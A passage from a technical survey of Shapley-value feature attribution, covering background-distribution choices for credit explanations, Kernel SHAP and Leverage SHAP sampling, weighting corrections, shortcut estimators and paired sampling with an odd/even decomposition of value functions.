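Matching the reference group to the applicant on a feature tends to shrink that feature's attribution, because the applicant and the group then differ less on it. A lender could therefore play down almost any reason for a refusal through its choice of group. Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, leaves some room for this. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, its official interpretations describe two comparisons, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and one with all applicants.

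### Real rows near the average prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes a group for the most common question, why a prediction differs from the model's average. The full dataset has the right average, but it includes rows with predictions far above and far below it. Hentschel would keep only real rows that the model already places near the average. Formally, the neutral level $f_0$ and the background distribution $Q_N$ are

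$$f_0=\mathbb{E}[f(X)],\qquad Q_N=P\bigl(X \mid f(X)=f_0\bigr).$$

Few rows have a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so the definition is a limit. It takes the rows in a band around $f_0$ and lets the band narrow as the dataset grows. A real background has a band of some width, and Hentschel recommends reporting how far its average prediction is from neutral. For a set $S$ of $m$ rows, this gap is

$$\varepsilon=\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S} f(x_i)-f_0\right|.$$

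To select a fixed number of rows, his software does the following:

1. Compute the model's prediction for every row, and the neutral level.
2. Take the $m$ rows with predictions nearest the neutral level.
3. Slide this window up or down the ordered predictions, always keeping $m$ rows, until the gap is as small as possible.

Suppose ten applicants have predicted risks of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 16, 20 and 25 per cent. Their average, 10 per cent, is the neutral level. The four applicants nearest to it have risks of 6, 7, 8 and 9 per cent, which average 7.5. Moving the selection one place up the list replaces 6 with 16 and raises the average to 10, but the group then includes an applicant whose predicted risk is 60 per cent above the neutral level.

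A classifier with several classes outputs one score per class, and Hentschel subtracts the average of these scores from each. All classes share one background, so each feature's attributions then sum to zero across the classes. The software measures distance in standardised units and slides the window in the direction that offsets the initial gap.

### A regression and a digit classifier

Hentschel's first test uses the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$ with two independent standard normal features. The neutral level is 2, but the model's prediction for the average input, (0, 0), is 1. The table gives attributions averaged over many explained cases.

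| Background | Rows | Average prediction | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Constructed neutral point | 1 | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| Random rows | 100 | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Simulated neutral rows | 100 | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| Real neutral rows | 101 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

Hentschel reports explaining one million cases. With that many, the two attributions in each neutral row should sum to almost exactly zero. They sum to 0.06, more than 20 times the expected sampling error, so the actual number of cases was probably much smaller. The comparison between backgrounds is still valid because each was used to explain the same cases.

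The simulated rows come from the true distribution of the features, and the real rows nearly reproduce their result. The selection procedure therefore finds the group it is meant to find. Whether that group is the right one is a separate matter, and the example is simple enough to check. The model has no interactions, so each attribution is the feature's own term minus that term's average over the background:

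$$\phi_1=(x_1-1)^2-\mathbb{E}_Q[(X_1-1)^2],\qquad \phi_2=x_2-\mathbb{E}_Q[X_2].$$

The two averages are 2 and 0 in the full population, but about 1.44 and 0.56 among the real neutral rows. A few extreme values of $x_1$ raise the mean prediction to 2, and most rows that reach 2 do so partly because their $x_2$ is above average.

For the case (0, 0), the prediction is 1. The full population gives attributions of (−1, 0), and the neutral rows give (−0.44, −0.56). Both have a base value of 2 and a total of −1, so equal base values don't guarantee equal attributions, as in the product example. With the neutral background, $x_2$ receives more than half of the shortfall, although its value in this case is average. That makes sense as a comparison with people who score 2, but it would mislead most readers about what is unusual in this case.

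Hentschel also selected the background 1,000 times. With random rows, the standard deviation of each attribution's average was about 13 per cent of its typical size. With neutral rows it was zero, because the same data and model always produce the same background. But if the intended reference group is the full population, attributions from neutral rows are wrong by 0.56 for both features in every case, while those from 100 random rows have typical errors of about 0.24 and 0.10.

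The second test used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Hentschel trained a neural network on 70 per cent of them, and it correctly classified 98 per cent of the other 540. He explained its predictions for those 540 images using five backgrounds. The last column shows the average number of the ten most important pixels that two repetitions had in common.

| Background | Gap from neutral level | Top-ten overlap |
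|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 100% |
| Average image | 0.83 | 100% |
| 100 random images | 0.27 | 92% |
| 100 simulated images | 0.28 | 93% |
| 100 real neutral images | 0.16 | 100% |

The neutral images have the smallest gap and no variation between runs. The black image is just as repeatable but has by far the largest gap, so repeatability is not evidence that a background is right. By the square-root rule, roughly 280 random images would reduce the gap to 0.16. The full training set of 1,257 images would also be deterministic, with a gap of zero by definition, but would take about 13 times as much computation.

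The gap also describes only the background's average prediction, and a confident classifier may have hardly any rows with predictions near its neutral level. Suppose 90 applicants have a predicted risk of about 1 per cent and ten have about 91 per cent, so the mean is 10 per cent. A window with nine applicants from the first group and one from the second has a gap of zero, but none of them has a predicted risk near 10 per cent. A report on a neutral background should therefore give the spread of its individual predictions as well as the gap.

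Hentschel acknowledges that combining a neutral row with the explained case can produce an input that is neither neutral nor plausible. Any harm from this could not show up in his regression, because its features don't interact. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce the problem by switching related fields together. They treat credit balance, limit and utilisation as one block, because replacing only one of them would produce an impossible record.

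### Comparisons with the decision threshold

Applicants usually care less about the average than about the threshold between acceptance and refusal. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, construct an artificial input that lies on this threshold. For a model with a single layer, they set every feature to the same percentile of risk and raise that percentile from zero until the model's output reaches the threshold. At the 70th percentile, for example, debt is higher than for 70 per cent of people and income is lower than for 70 per cent.

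For networks with hidden layers, Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer model and search backwards from the output, which yields many reference points. A network with hidden layers of ten and five units would need 50, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on a sample of credit card clients. As they removed features in order of importance, only the threshold baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero in every dataset. That end point is expected, because the baseline's output is 0.5 by construction. In a second test, they removed the top features and retrained the model. Rows from the dataset did best on the synthetic data and the threshold baseline did best on the credit data, and they conclude that the two rank features equally well.

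A constructed point can be far from any real person, and more than one point may qualify. The "constructed neutral point" in Hentschel's regression imitates this method but targets the average prediction instead of a threshold. His figures fit a point with both features at 1.62, around their 95th percentile. But the model gives the same prediction when both are −0.62, around the 27th percentile. Using that second point would change the average attributions from (1.68, −1.62) to about (−0.55, 0.61), reversing both signs. Izzo and colleagues' single-layer method assumes that the output only rises as the percentile rises, which is not true of this model.

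*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) uses real people instead, with a different group for each applicant. For a refused applicant, the background is the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. The explanation also shows whether this group has higher or lower values than the applicant on each feature, because an attribution alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower that feature.

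To test whether this helps people reverse a refusal, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who change only their top-ranked features, in the indicated directions, until the model accepts them. They measured the total change in percentiles this took. The table compares the 100 neighbours with a background of everyone who got the other outcome. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the neighbours led to a smaller total change, minus the percentage in which they led to a larger one.

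| Dataset | Top feature changed | Top 3 changed | Top 5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.2 | 9.7 |

The neighbours did better when applicants changed several features, but worse on both credit datasets when applicants changed only one. Part of the advantage may come from using directions specific to each applicant, whereas the other backgrounds had to use one direction per feature for everyone. The number of neighbours also matters. The HELOC figure for three features fell to −18.1 with a single neighbour, and the wine figure fell to −26.6 with 1,000.

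The neighbours are past the acceptance threshold, so the attributions do not sum exactly to the distance from acceptance. Albini and colleagues could nearly close this gap by moving each neighbour to the boundary, but the moved neighbours are no longer real people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used software to generate altered cases with the opposite outcome and found that the resulting explanations were unstable and spread credit over many features. This result may not apply to real neighbours.

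### When to use the full population

Neutral, threshold and counterfactual backgrounds all depend on the model. If a lender retrains its model, the reference group changes too, and a new explanation may differ because of the model, the group or both. With a fixed background, the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of their separate attributions. Albini and colleagues note that this generally fails when the background depends on the model.

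The full population avoids these problems. It stays the same for every applicant and every version of the model, so explanations can be compared directly, and a lender can describe it simply as "all applicants." Random samples also converge on it, which is why Hwang and colleagues use the full training data as their reference. Lee and colleagues add that the choice between the training data and all available data makes little difference unless their distributions differ.

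These are good reasons to make it the default when nobody has specified a comparison. But the obvious comparison for a refused applicant is with the people the lender accepted, and including other refused applicants in the average only makes that comparison less clear. Accepted applicants as a whole are also a broader group, and harder to manipulate, than a set of neighbours matched on features the lender chooses.

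A faithfulness score may not show which background to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a study of neural networks that model physical systems, compared a background of zeros with one that used each sample's average. The attributions for one simulated flow differed greatly between the two, but the choice of background barely affected the faithfulness scores. The study recommends reporting the background with the attributions.

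### Attribution ranges for an uncertain population

A lender that chooses "all applicants" as its reference group may still not know exactly what that population looks like. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculate how much an attribution could vary across a set of plausible populations. They assume that every feature is either 0 or 1 and that the features are independent, so a population can be described by the share of 1s for each feature. The analyst gives a range for each share.

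In their main example, a classifier accepts any case with at most one of three features. Think of these as warning signs on a loan application: a late payment, a recently opened account and high debt. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the shares of the population with each sign, and explain the acceptance of an applicant who has none. Her lack of high debt raises the chance of acceptance by $r(p+q-2pq)$ if it enters the calculation first, by $qr$ if only the late-payment feature is already present, by $pr$ if only the recent-account feature is, and by nothing if it enters last. With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, its attribution is

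$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\frac{r\,(3p+3q-4pq)}{6}.$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1/2 and $r$ is 3/4, debt receives 0.25 and the other two features receive 0.19 each. If $r$ is 1/4 instead, debt receives 0.08 and the others 0.15 each. Changing $r$ alone moves debt from the most important feature to the least important, even though the applicant and the classifier are the same.

When all shares but one are fixed, the attribution changes linearly with the remaining share, so its highest and lowest values occur where every share is at an end of its range. There are 256 such combinations for eight features and over a million for 20. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given level is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case.

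A range of attributions can include zero for different reasons. Suppose $p$ is 1/2, $q$ is between 1/2 and 1, and $r$ is between 0 and 1/2. The attribution for debt then runs from 0 to 0.21. It is zero only when $r$ is zero, because if nobody in the population has high debt, not having it doesn't distinguish the applicant. The classifier still uses debt, and no population in this range makes the attribution negative.

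If the range of possible attributions extends on both sides of zero, even the sign is unknown. Suppose a linear credit score adds one point per thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the population's average income is between $36,000 and $42,000, the attribution is between +4 and −2. The lender can't say whether her income helped or hurt her relative to the population. But it would be wrong to say that income was irrelevant, because a feature the model never uses has a marginal attribution of exactly zero for every population.

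Cifuentes and colleagues applied the method to 20,640 records of California housing. They converted the eight features to 0 or 1, trained a decision tree to predict whether prices were above average, and explained 20 cases. To set the range for each share, they drew five samples and took the median estimate plus or minus one standard deviation.

In one case, with samples of 0.4 per cent of the data, the ranges for income and closeness to the ocean overlapped, and income ranked first in four of the 256 extreme combinations. With samples of 6.4 per cent, closeness to the ocean always ranked first. At that sample size, the top three features still depended on the population in four of the 20 cases. Even with samples of 12.8 per cent, the full ranking was uncertain in ten cases.

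The ranking of features can be stable even when their attribution ranges overlap. The range for housing age overlapped with those of three other features, but housing age ranked above all three in every combination, because populations that lowered its attribution also lowered theirs. A comparison of two features should therefore use the range of the difference between their attributions.

These ranges cover only uncertainty about the population. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead keep the background fixed and examine how the attributions would change if a few more training cases with unknown outcomes altered the tree's predictions. For example, if 20 of the 60 cases in one branch defaulted, one extra case would put the predicted risk between 20/61 and 21/61.

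The independence assumption is a serious limit for credit data, where income, debt and payment history are related. A simpler calculation keeps those relationships when the uncertainty is about how to mix a few known groups of real applicants. A marginal attribution is an average over background rows, so the attribution for any mixture lies between the lowest and highest attributions for the individual groups. For Merrick and Taly's borrower, the two explanations in their table are enough to show that any mixture of all applicants and accepted applicants gives the debt ratio an attribution between 0.00 and 0.03.

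## Choosing which coalitions to sample: Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP

The choice of coalitions affects the computed attributions even when the value function and background data are fixed. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, ICLR 2025) fits the same surrogate as Kernel SHAP but chooses the coalitions differently.

### The Kernel SHAP regression

In its basic form, Kernel SHAP works as follows for a model with $n$ features:

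1. Draw a coalition size $s$ from 1 to $n-1$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, and pick $s$ features at random. Repeat until the budget runs out.
2. Compute $v(S)$ for each sampled coalition by running the model on its hybrid inputs. Compute $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ as well.
3. Fit a surrogate that starts at $v(\varnothing)$ and adds a fixed amount $\beta_j$ for each feature $j$ that is present. The amounts must sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
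4. Report the fitted $\beta_j$ as the attributions.

If the calculation could include every coalition, step 3 would solve

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subsetneq N} k(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

subject to the condition on the sum. Step 1 draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight $k(S)$, so the sampled regression can count every draw equally.

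In the product example with both background rows, $v$ is 0 for $x_1$ alone, 1.5 for $x_2$ alone and 6 for both. The regression finds the coefficients closest to 0 and 1.5 that add up to 6. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so it divides the shortfall of 4.5 equally and returns (2.25, 3.75), the exact Shapley values. The surrogate fits badly, missing by 2.25 on both of these coalitions, but a poor fit doesn't make the attributions wrong when the regression includes every coalition.

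Charnes and colleagues proved the general result in 1988. With the weights $k(S)$, the solution has a simple form:

$$\beta_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}k(S)\,v(S)+c,$$

where the sum covers the same coalitions as before and $c$ is the same for every feature and makes the total come out right. After working out $c$, one can collect everything that multiplies a given $v(S)$. If $S$ contains feature $i$, the multiplier is $k(S)(n-s)/(n-1)$, which equals $(s-1)!\,(n-s)!/n!$. If it doesn't, the multiplier is $-k(S)\,s/(n-1)$, or $-s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. These are the multipliers of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, so the two calculations give the same answer for any model.

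When only some coalitions are sampled, the surrogate's misfit causes error in the attributions, because the missing coalitions would have changed the coefficients. If each feature adds a fixed amount, however, *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of sampled Kernel SHAP, notes that the attributions are exact once the sample has enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. For other models, both Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP converge on the exact values as the sample approaches the full set, although *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that practical budgets are often orders of magnitude smaller than that.

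The SHAP package's default budget of $2n+2048$ samples is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features, so the choice of which coalitions to draw affects default explanations only when there are 12 or more features.

### Leverage scores

A leverage score measures how strongly a point in a regression can pull the fit towards itself. If nine points lie close together and a tenth lies far to the right, the tenth largely determines the slope of the fitted line, and a sample that misses it may give a very different line. The score depends on a point's position and weight but not on its outcome, so we can compute it before running the model.

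In the Kernel SHAP regression, the position of a coalition is its pattern of present and absent features. The sum of all the coefficients is already known, so a coalition is informative only about how they differ from one another. Its pattern deviates from an even spread by $s(n-s)/n$, the sum of squared deviations from the average entry. With ten features, this is 0.9 for a single feature and 2.5 for five. Multiplying by the regression weight gives the leverage score:

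$$\ell(S)=\frac{n}{n-1}\,k(S)\,\frac{s(n-s)}{n}=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The factor $s(n-s)$ cancels, so each coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size, and the scores within each size add up to 1. Sampling in proportion to leverage therefore means drawing a size uniformly and then a coalition uniformly from those of that size. The Shapley formula also gives every size the same total weight.

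The table shows how the two methods would divide their draws among coalition sizes for ten features. Each percentage is for one size, so sizes 1 and 9 together receive 39.3 per cent of Kernel SHAP's draws.

| Coalition size | Coalitions of that size | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 7.4% | 11.1% |
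| 5 | 252 | 7.1% | 11.1% |

The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features, coalitions of size 1 and 99 still make up about 20 per cent of Kernel SHAP's draws but only 2 per cent of Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP doesn't draw coalitions in proportion to $k(S)$, so it has to correct by weighting each sampled coalition by $k(S)$ divided by its chance of selection.

### What the guarantees cover

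Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs on the order of $n\log n$ evaluations of $v$ to nearly minimize the regression objective, the weighted sum of squared misfits over all coalitions. The exact Shapley values give the smallest possible value of this objective, $R$. With high probability, the coefficients fitted to the sample give a value of at most $(1+\varepsilon)R$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more evaluations.

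Attributions can have noticeable errors even when their objective is close to the minimum. In the product example, the minimum objective $R$ is 5.06. The incorrect attributions (3, 3) give an objective of 5.63, only 11 per cent higher, but each is off by 0.75.

Getting from the objective to the attributions takes one more step. For any coefficients $\beta$ with the correct sum, the objective equals $R$ plus $\frac{n-1}{n}\|\beta-\phi\|^2$, where $\phi$ is the vector of exact Shapley values. The theorem therefore implies

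$$\|\beta-\phi\|^2\le\frac{n}{n-1}\,\varepsilon R.$$

Musco and Witter express this as a relative error. They define $\gamma$ as the surrogate's squared misfit divided by the squared size of its fitted part. The squared error is then at most $\varepsilon\gamma$ times the squared length of $\phi$.

This bound is weak when interactions dominate and the attributions are small. Suppose a fraud detector outputs 0 for both the background and the explained case but 1 for every hybrid input, because the hybrids resemble no case in its training data. By symmetry, every attribution is zero. With ten features, $R$ is 5.09, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows a typical error of 0.24 per feature. No relative guarantee is possible because the true attributions are zero. Unrealistic hybrids can therefore make an explanation harder to estimate even when they don't change the attributions.

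Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, analysed it and Leverage SHAP together. Their theorem limits the attribution error directly. For leverage sampling, the number of evaluations needed to bring $\|\beta-\phi\|$ below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of order

$$\frac{nR}{\delta t^2}+n\log\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

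The misfit $R$ appears here too, so models with strong interactions still require many sampled coalitions. The bound for Kernel SHAP's sampling is at most a factor of order $\log n$ worse. It can be better, by a factor of up to about $n/\log n$, if the surrogate fits badly mainly on very small and very large coalitions, which Kernel SHAP samples most heavily. Chen and colleagues constructed such a model, and Kernel SHAP's sampling clearly outperformed leverage sampling on it. They leave open whether it has the same advantage on models used in practice.

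Chen and colleagues also propose sampling coalitions in proportion to the geometric mean of the two sets of weights. This method's bound is at most a constant factor worse than that of leverage sampling, and can be better by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

A user can't calculate how many coalitions these bounds require for a particular explanation, because $R$ depends on the value of $v$ for every coalition. *Adalina* (2026) gives a bound that uses only the largest possible output instead of $R$, but the number of evaluations it requires is very large. The bound applies to a variant of Kernel SHAP that averages weighted values of $v$ instead of fitting a regression. For a model with 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, it guarantees a total error below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability after about 177,000 evaluations with Kernel SHAP's original sampling, compared with a default budget of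 2,088. With leverage sampling, the same guarantee requires 1.6 million evaluations, more than the 1,048,576 coalitions that exist.

These figures are upper limits, so the ninefold gap between them does not mean that leverage sampling is worse in practice. Both bounds grow as $n\log n$. For the regression version of Leverage SHAP, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives almost the same rate by a different method, with one extra logarithmic factor. None of this theory gives a useful budget for a 20-feature credit model.

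### Repeated draws and unstable weights

In its basic form, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with replacement, so the same one can come up several times. The software can reuse $v(S)$, but it weights the coalition in proportion to the number of times it was drawn, which is partly random. With ten features and 100 draws, a particular single-feature coalition should come up about twice, but it has a 14 per cent chance of not appearing and a 13 per cent chance of appearing four or more times. Two single-feature coalitions that should have equal weight can easily end up with weights of 1 and 4.

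Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace the random count with its expected value. Using $k(S)$ directly would be wrong, because a coalition that made it into the sample also has to stand in for similar ones that didn't. They therefore calculate the expected count given that the coalition appeared at least once. If $p_S$ is the chance of drawing $S$ and there are $L$ draws, the weight is

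$$w_S\propto\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L}.$$

With ten features and 100 draws, this gives an expected count of 2.28 for a sampled coalition of one feature and 1.01 for a sampled coalition of five. The ratio is 2.25 to 1, compared with 70 to 1 for the original weights $k(S)$. It is much smaller because only about one in 36 of the five-feature coalitions is sampled, so each sampled one represents many others. As the number of draws grows, the corrected weights approach the original ones.

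The correction removes the randomness in the weights for a given set of coalitions, but the set still changes from run to run, so the explanations do too.

Leverage SHAP avoids repeats by sampling coalitions without replacement. In the regression, it divides each coalition's usual weight by its chance of inclusion. Suppose the budget allows 100 coalitions of ten features, besides the empty and full ones. Dividing these equally among the nine sizes would give 11.1 per size, but there are only ten coalitions of size 1 and ten of size 9. The method includes all 20 and draws an average of 11.4 from each of the other sizes. A coalition of five features then has a 4.5 per cent chance of inclusion, so the regression multiplies its usual weight by 22.

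The SHAP package combines the two approaches. According to Olsen and Jullum, it includes every coalition of a given size when the budget is large enough that each is expected to come up, starting with the smallest and largest sizes. It samples from the remaining sizes with replacement. With ten features and a budget of 100, it includes all coalitions of sizes 1 and 9, but it needs a budget of 268 to include all those of sizes 2 and 8.

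This makes the two methods much closer than they appear from the earlier percentages. Of the remaining 80 draws, the SHAP package gives about 14.6 to size 2 and 9.3 to size 5, while Leverage SHAP gives an expected 11.4 to each. With ten features and this budget, Leverage SHAP's advantage would have to come largely from avoiding repeats and using steadier weights.

Including all coalitions of a given size also saves time when the sample is large. In Olsen and Jullum's 20-feature experiment, sampling with replacement took 80.7 million draws on average to find all 1,048,576 coalitions, while the package's approach took 2.3 million. Computing $v(S)$ usually takes far longer than drawing coalitions, though, so the saving is usually a small part of the total running time.

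Olsen and Jullum tested their weights on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on a dataset of Portuguese red wines with 11 features. They computed $v(S)$ once for every coalition, so the sampling methods differed only in which stored values they used and how they weighted them. Their best method combined the SHAP package's approach with the corrected weights and with consistent pairing of complementary coalitions, which reduces the variance. It needed 5 to 50 per cent fewer coalitions than the package for the same average error. For three example wines, 100 to 200 of the 2,048 coalitions gave attributions close to the exact ones. These experiments used conditional Shapley values, but the weights don't depend on how the software fills absent features.

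### Tests against exact values

Musco and Witter measured each method's error against exact Shapley values on eight datasets. Leverage SHAP consistently did better than even the SHAP package's optimised version of Kernel SHAP, with roughly 50 per cent lower error. The two methods also handle repeats and weights differently, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing coalition sizes uniformly.

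Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using one implementation for all the sampling distributions, which they tested on eight tabular datasets with up to 101 features. Each explanation used a single background row, and an algorithm for tree models computed the exact values for that same row, so the background contributed no estimation error. Over 100 random seeds, leverage sampling was slightly more accurate than the compromise distribution and more clearly ahead of Kernel SHAP's distribution. The choice of coalition sizes therefore does seem to matter in itself, at least for boosted trees.

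For the regression method, Chen and colleagues found that sampling with replacement was more accurate than sampling without replacement on some datasets. With many features, a middle-sized coalition is rarely drawn twice, so preventing repeats among these coalitions helps little. But when the budget is close to the total number of coalitions, sampling with replacement wastes evaluations on repeats instead of evaluating the remaining coalitions.

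The results on images were mixed as well. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the SHAP package's Kernel SHAP ranked the pixels in nearly the correct order after 100,000 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that testing the smallest and largest coalitions first may have helped.

The theorem for Leverage SHAP also doesn't cover the version of the method used in the experiments. According to the documentation for shapiq, a Python library that includes the method, the theorem applies when the number of coalitions of each size is random. Musco and Witter's released code and reported experiments fix these numbers in advance. Fixing them removes a source of variation, so it is unlikely to make the estimates worse.

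In practice, $v(S)$ is often an estimate itself, because it averages over a small background. Musco and Witter simulated the error in this estimate by adding Gaussian noise to $v(S)$, and the attributions became less accurate as the noise increased. Random noise is a poor model of the error from a small background. Noise that is independent for each coalition partly cancels in the regression. With ten features and all coalitions included, such noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every $v(S)$ leaves a standard deviation of only about $0.2\sigma$ in each attribution.

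Kernel SHAP normally uses the same background rows for every coalition, so the errors in $v(S)$ are related and may not cancel. In the product example, the unbalanced sample of ten background rows gave $x_1$ a value of 1.95 instead of 2.25, even with all four coalitions. Leverage SHAP would also return 1.95, and a larger coalition budget could not correct the error. A test with real background samples of different sizes would show how much of the 50 per cent improvement remains when the background also contributes error.

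### Using only the smallest perturbations

A more drastic way to get repeatable explanations is to stop sampling coalitions at random. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) explained one bean from a dry-bean dataset 20 times, using 200 coalitions and keeping the four most important features. The Jaccard index for all 20 feature sets together was 0.74.

Kelodjou and colleagues traced the instability to the random choice of coalitions. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP includes all 240 coalitions with one or two features present or absent, then samples the other 960 at random from all the remaining sizes. Their method instead completes one size at a time, together with its complementary size, and samples at random only when the remaining budget is too small to complete the next pair. When the budget exactly completes a size, no coalitions are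 sampled at random and the index rises to 1. This supports their diagnosis, because it shows that nothing else in the procedure was varying.

Their fastest version uses only the smallest perturbations, in which exactly one feature is present or exactly one is absent. It needs $2n$ coalitions, or 46 for a credit dataset with 23 features. For each feature, it averages the effect of adding it to the empty coalition and the effect of adding it last:

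$$\tilde\phi_j=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{j\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\bigr].$$

It then adds the same amount to every $\tilde\phi_j$ so that the attributions have the correct sum.

For two or three features, these perturbations include every coalition, so the result is exact. With four, they leave out the six coalitions of size 2. For example, a lender's model might add 1 point only if an applicant passes all three of its checks, and not use her postcode. She passes all three, while the background applicant fails them all. The exact attributions are 1/3 for each check and 0 for the postcode. The shortcut first gives each check 0.5, the average of the 0 points it adds on its own and the 1 point it adds when it comes last. The attributions then sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the shortcut subtracts 0.125 from each of the four features. Each check ends up with 0.375 and the postcode with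 −0.125.

The shortcut has therefore given a negative attribution to a feature the model never uses. Kelodjou and colleagues prove that their method keeps the Shapley value's linearity, symmetry and correct total. They do not prove that a feature with no effect receives zero attribution.

The change can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the postcode adds 0.4 points on its own. It should rank first, ahead of the checks at 0.33 each. The shortcut gives it 0.275 and each check 0.375, so it ranks last in every run.

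Kelodjou and colleagues compared the shortcut with exact values on five datasets. The table shows the average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the attributions are no better than giving every feature the same share.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movies | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Adult (income) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
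| Dry beans | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit card default | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They conclude that the scores stay close to the exact values in most cases. This is clearly true for the two regression datasets, housing and movies, but for the random forest on credit card data, the shortcut was on average hardly better than equal shares. Only ten customers were tested, so a few bad cases may have lowered that average, but the median was still only 0.21.

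Kelodjou and colleagues also found that the surrogate matched the model's outputs well even when fitted only to the smallest perturbations. But they scored it on the same coalitions they had used to fit it, so the test could not detect errors on the sizes the method leaves out. The version that completes further sizes is not limited to the smallest perturbations, and in their experiments it approximated the exact values about as well as Kernel SHAP.

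## Pairing each coalition with its complement: the OddSHAP benchmark

In paired sampling, whenever the software tests a coalition, it also tests the complement, which contains all the remaining features. If it tests age and income out of ten features, it also tests the other eight. Covert and Lee proposed this for Kernel SHAP in 2021, and the most accurate estimators now do it. A coalition and its complement have the same regression weight and leverage score, so pairing doesn't change the balance between coalition sizes.

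Experiments soon showed that pairing reduced errors, but no general explanation appeared until 2026. Part of every value function has no effect on the Shapley values, and pairing keeps that part out of the estimate.

### Odd and even parts

Write $\bar S$ for the complement of $S$. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

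$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. For a coalition $S$ of $s$ features, the multipliers of $v(S)$ and $v(\bar S)$ from the previous section have the same size but opposite signs. Grouping each coalition with its complement therefore gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

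The even part is equal for $S$ and $\bar S$, so it cancels in every bracket.

The table splits two games into their parts. One is the product example with both background rows, and the other has the values 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Features present | Product: value | Odd | Even | 0-1-1-0: value | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
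| $x_2$ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the product game, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is half of $(0-1.5)+(6-0)$, which is 2.25, as before. The 0-1-1-0 game is purely even, so both Shapley values are zero.

Such a game could come from a fraud model that outputs 1 when a card's country differs from the delivery country, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both countries are France in the explained purchase and Spain in the background row. Each feature adds 1 if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched on second, so its average contribution is zero. These attributions are exactly right, and they would be the same for a model that always outputs 0. But changing either country alone would change the fraud model's output to 1, so a reader who took zero to mean "irrelevant" would be wrong about both features.

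Without pairing, the even part can also cause estimation error. If Kernel SHAP samples only the coalition $\{x_1\}$ in this game, it fits the value of 1 and returns (1, −1). Adding the complement, $\{x_2\}$, gives (0, 0). The ten-feature fraud detector from the previous section outputs 1 for every hybrid input. Its misfit is also entirely even, so paired Kernel SHAP returns zero for every feature once it has enough different pairs to determine the coefficients.

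### From two-feature interactions to a general proof

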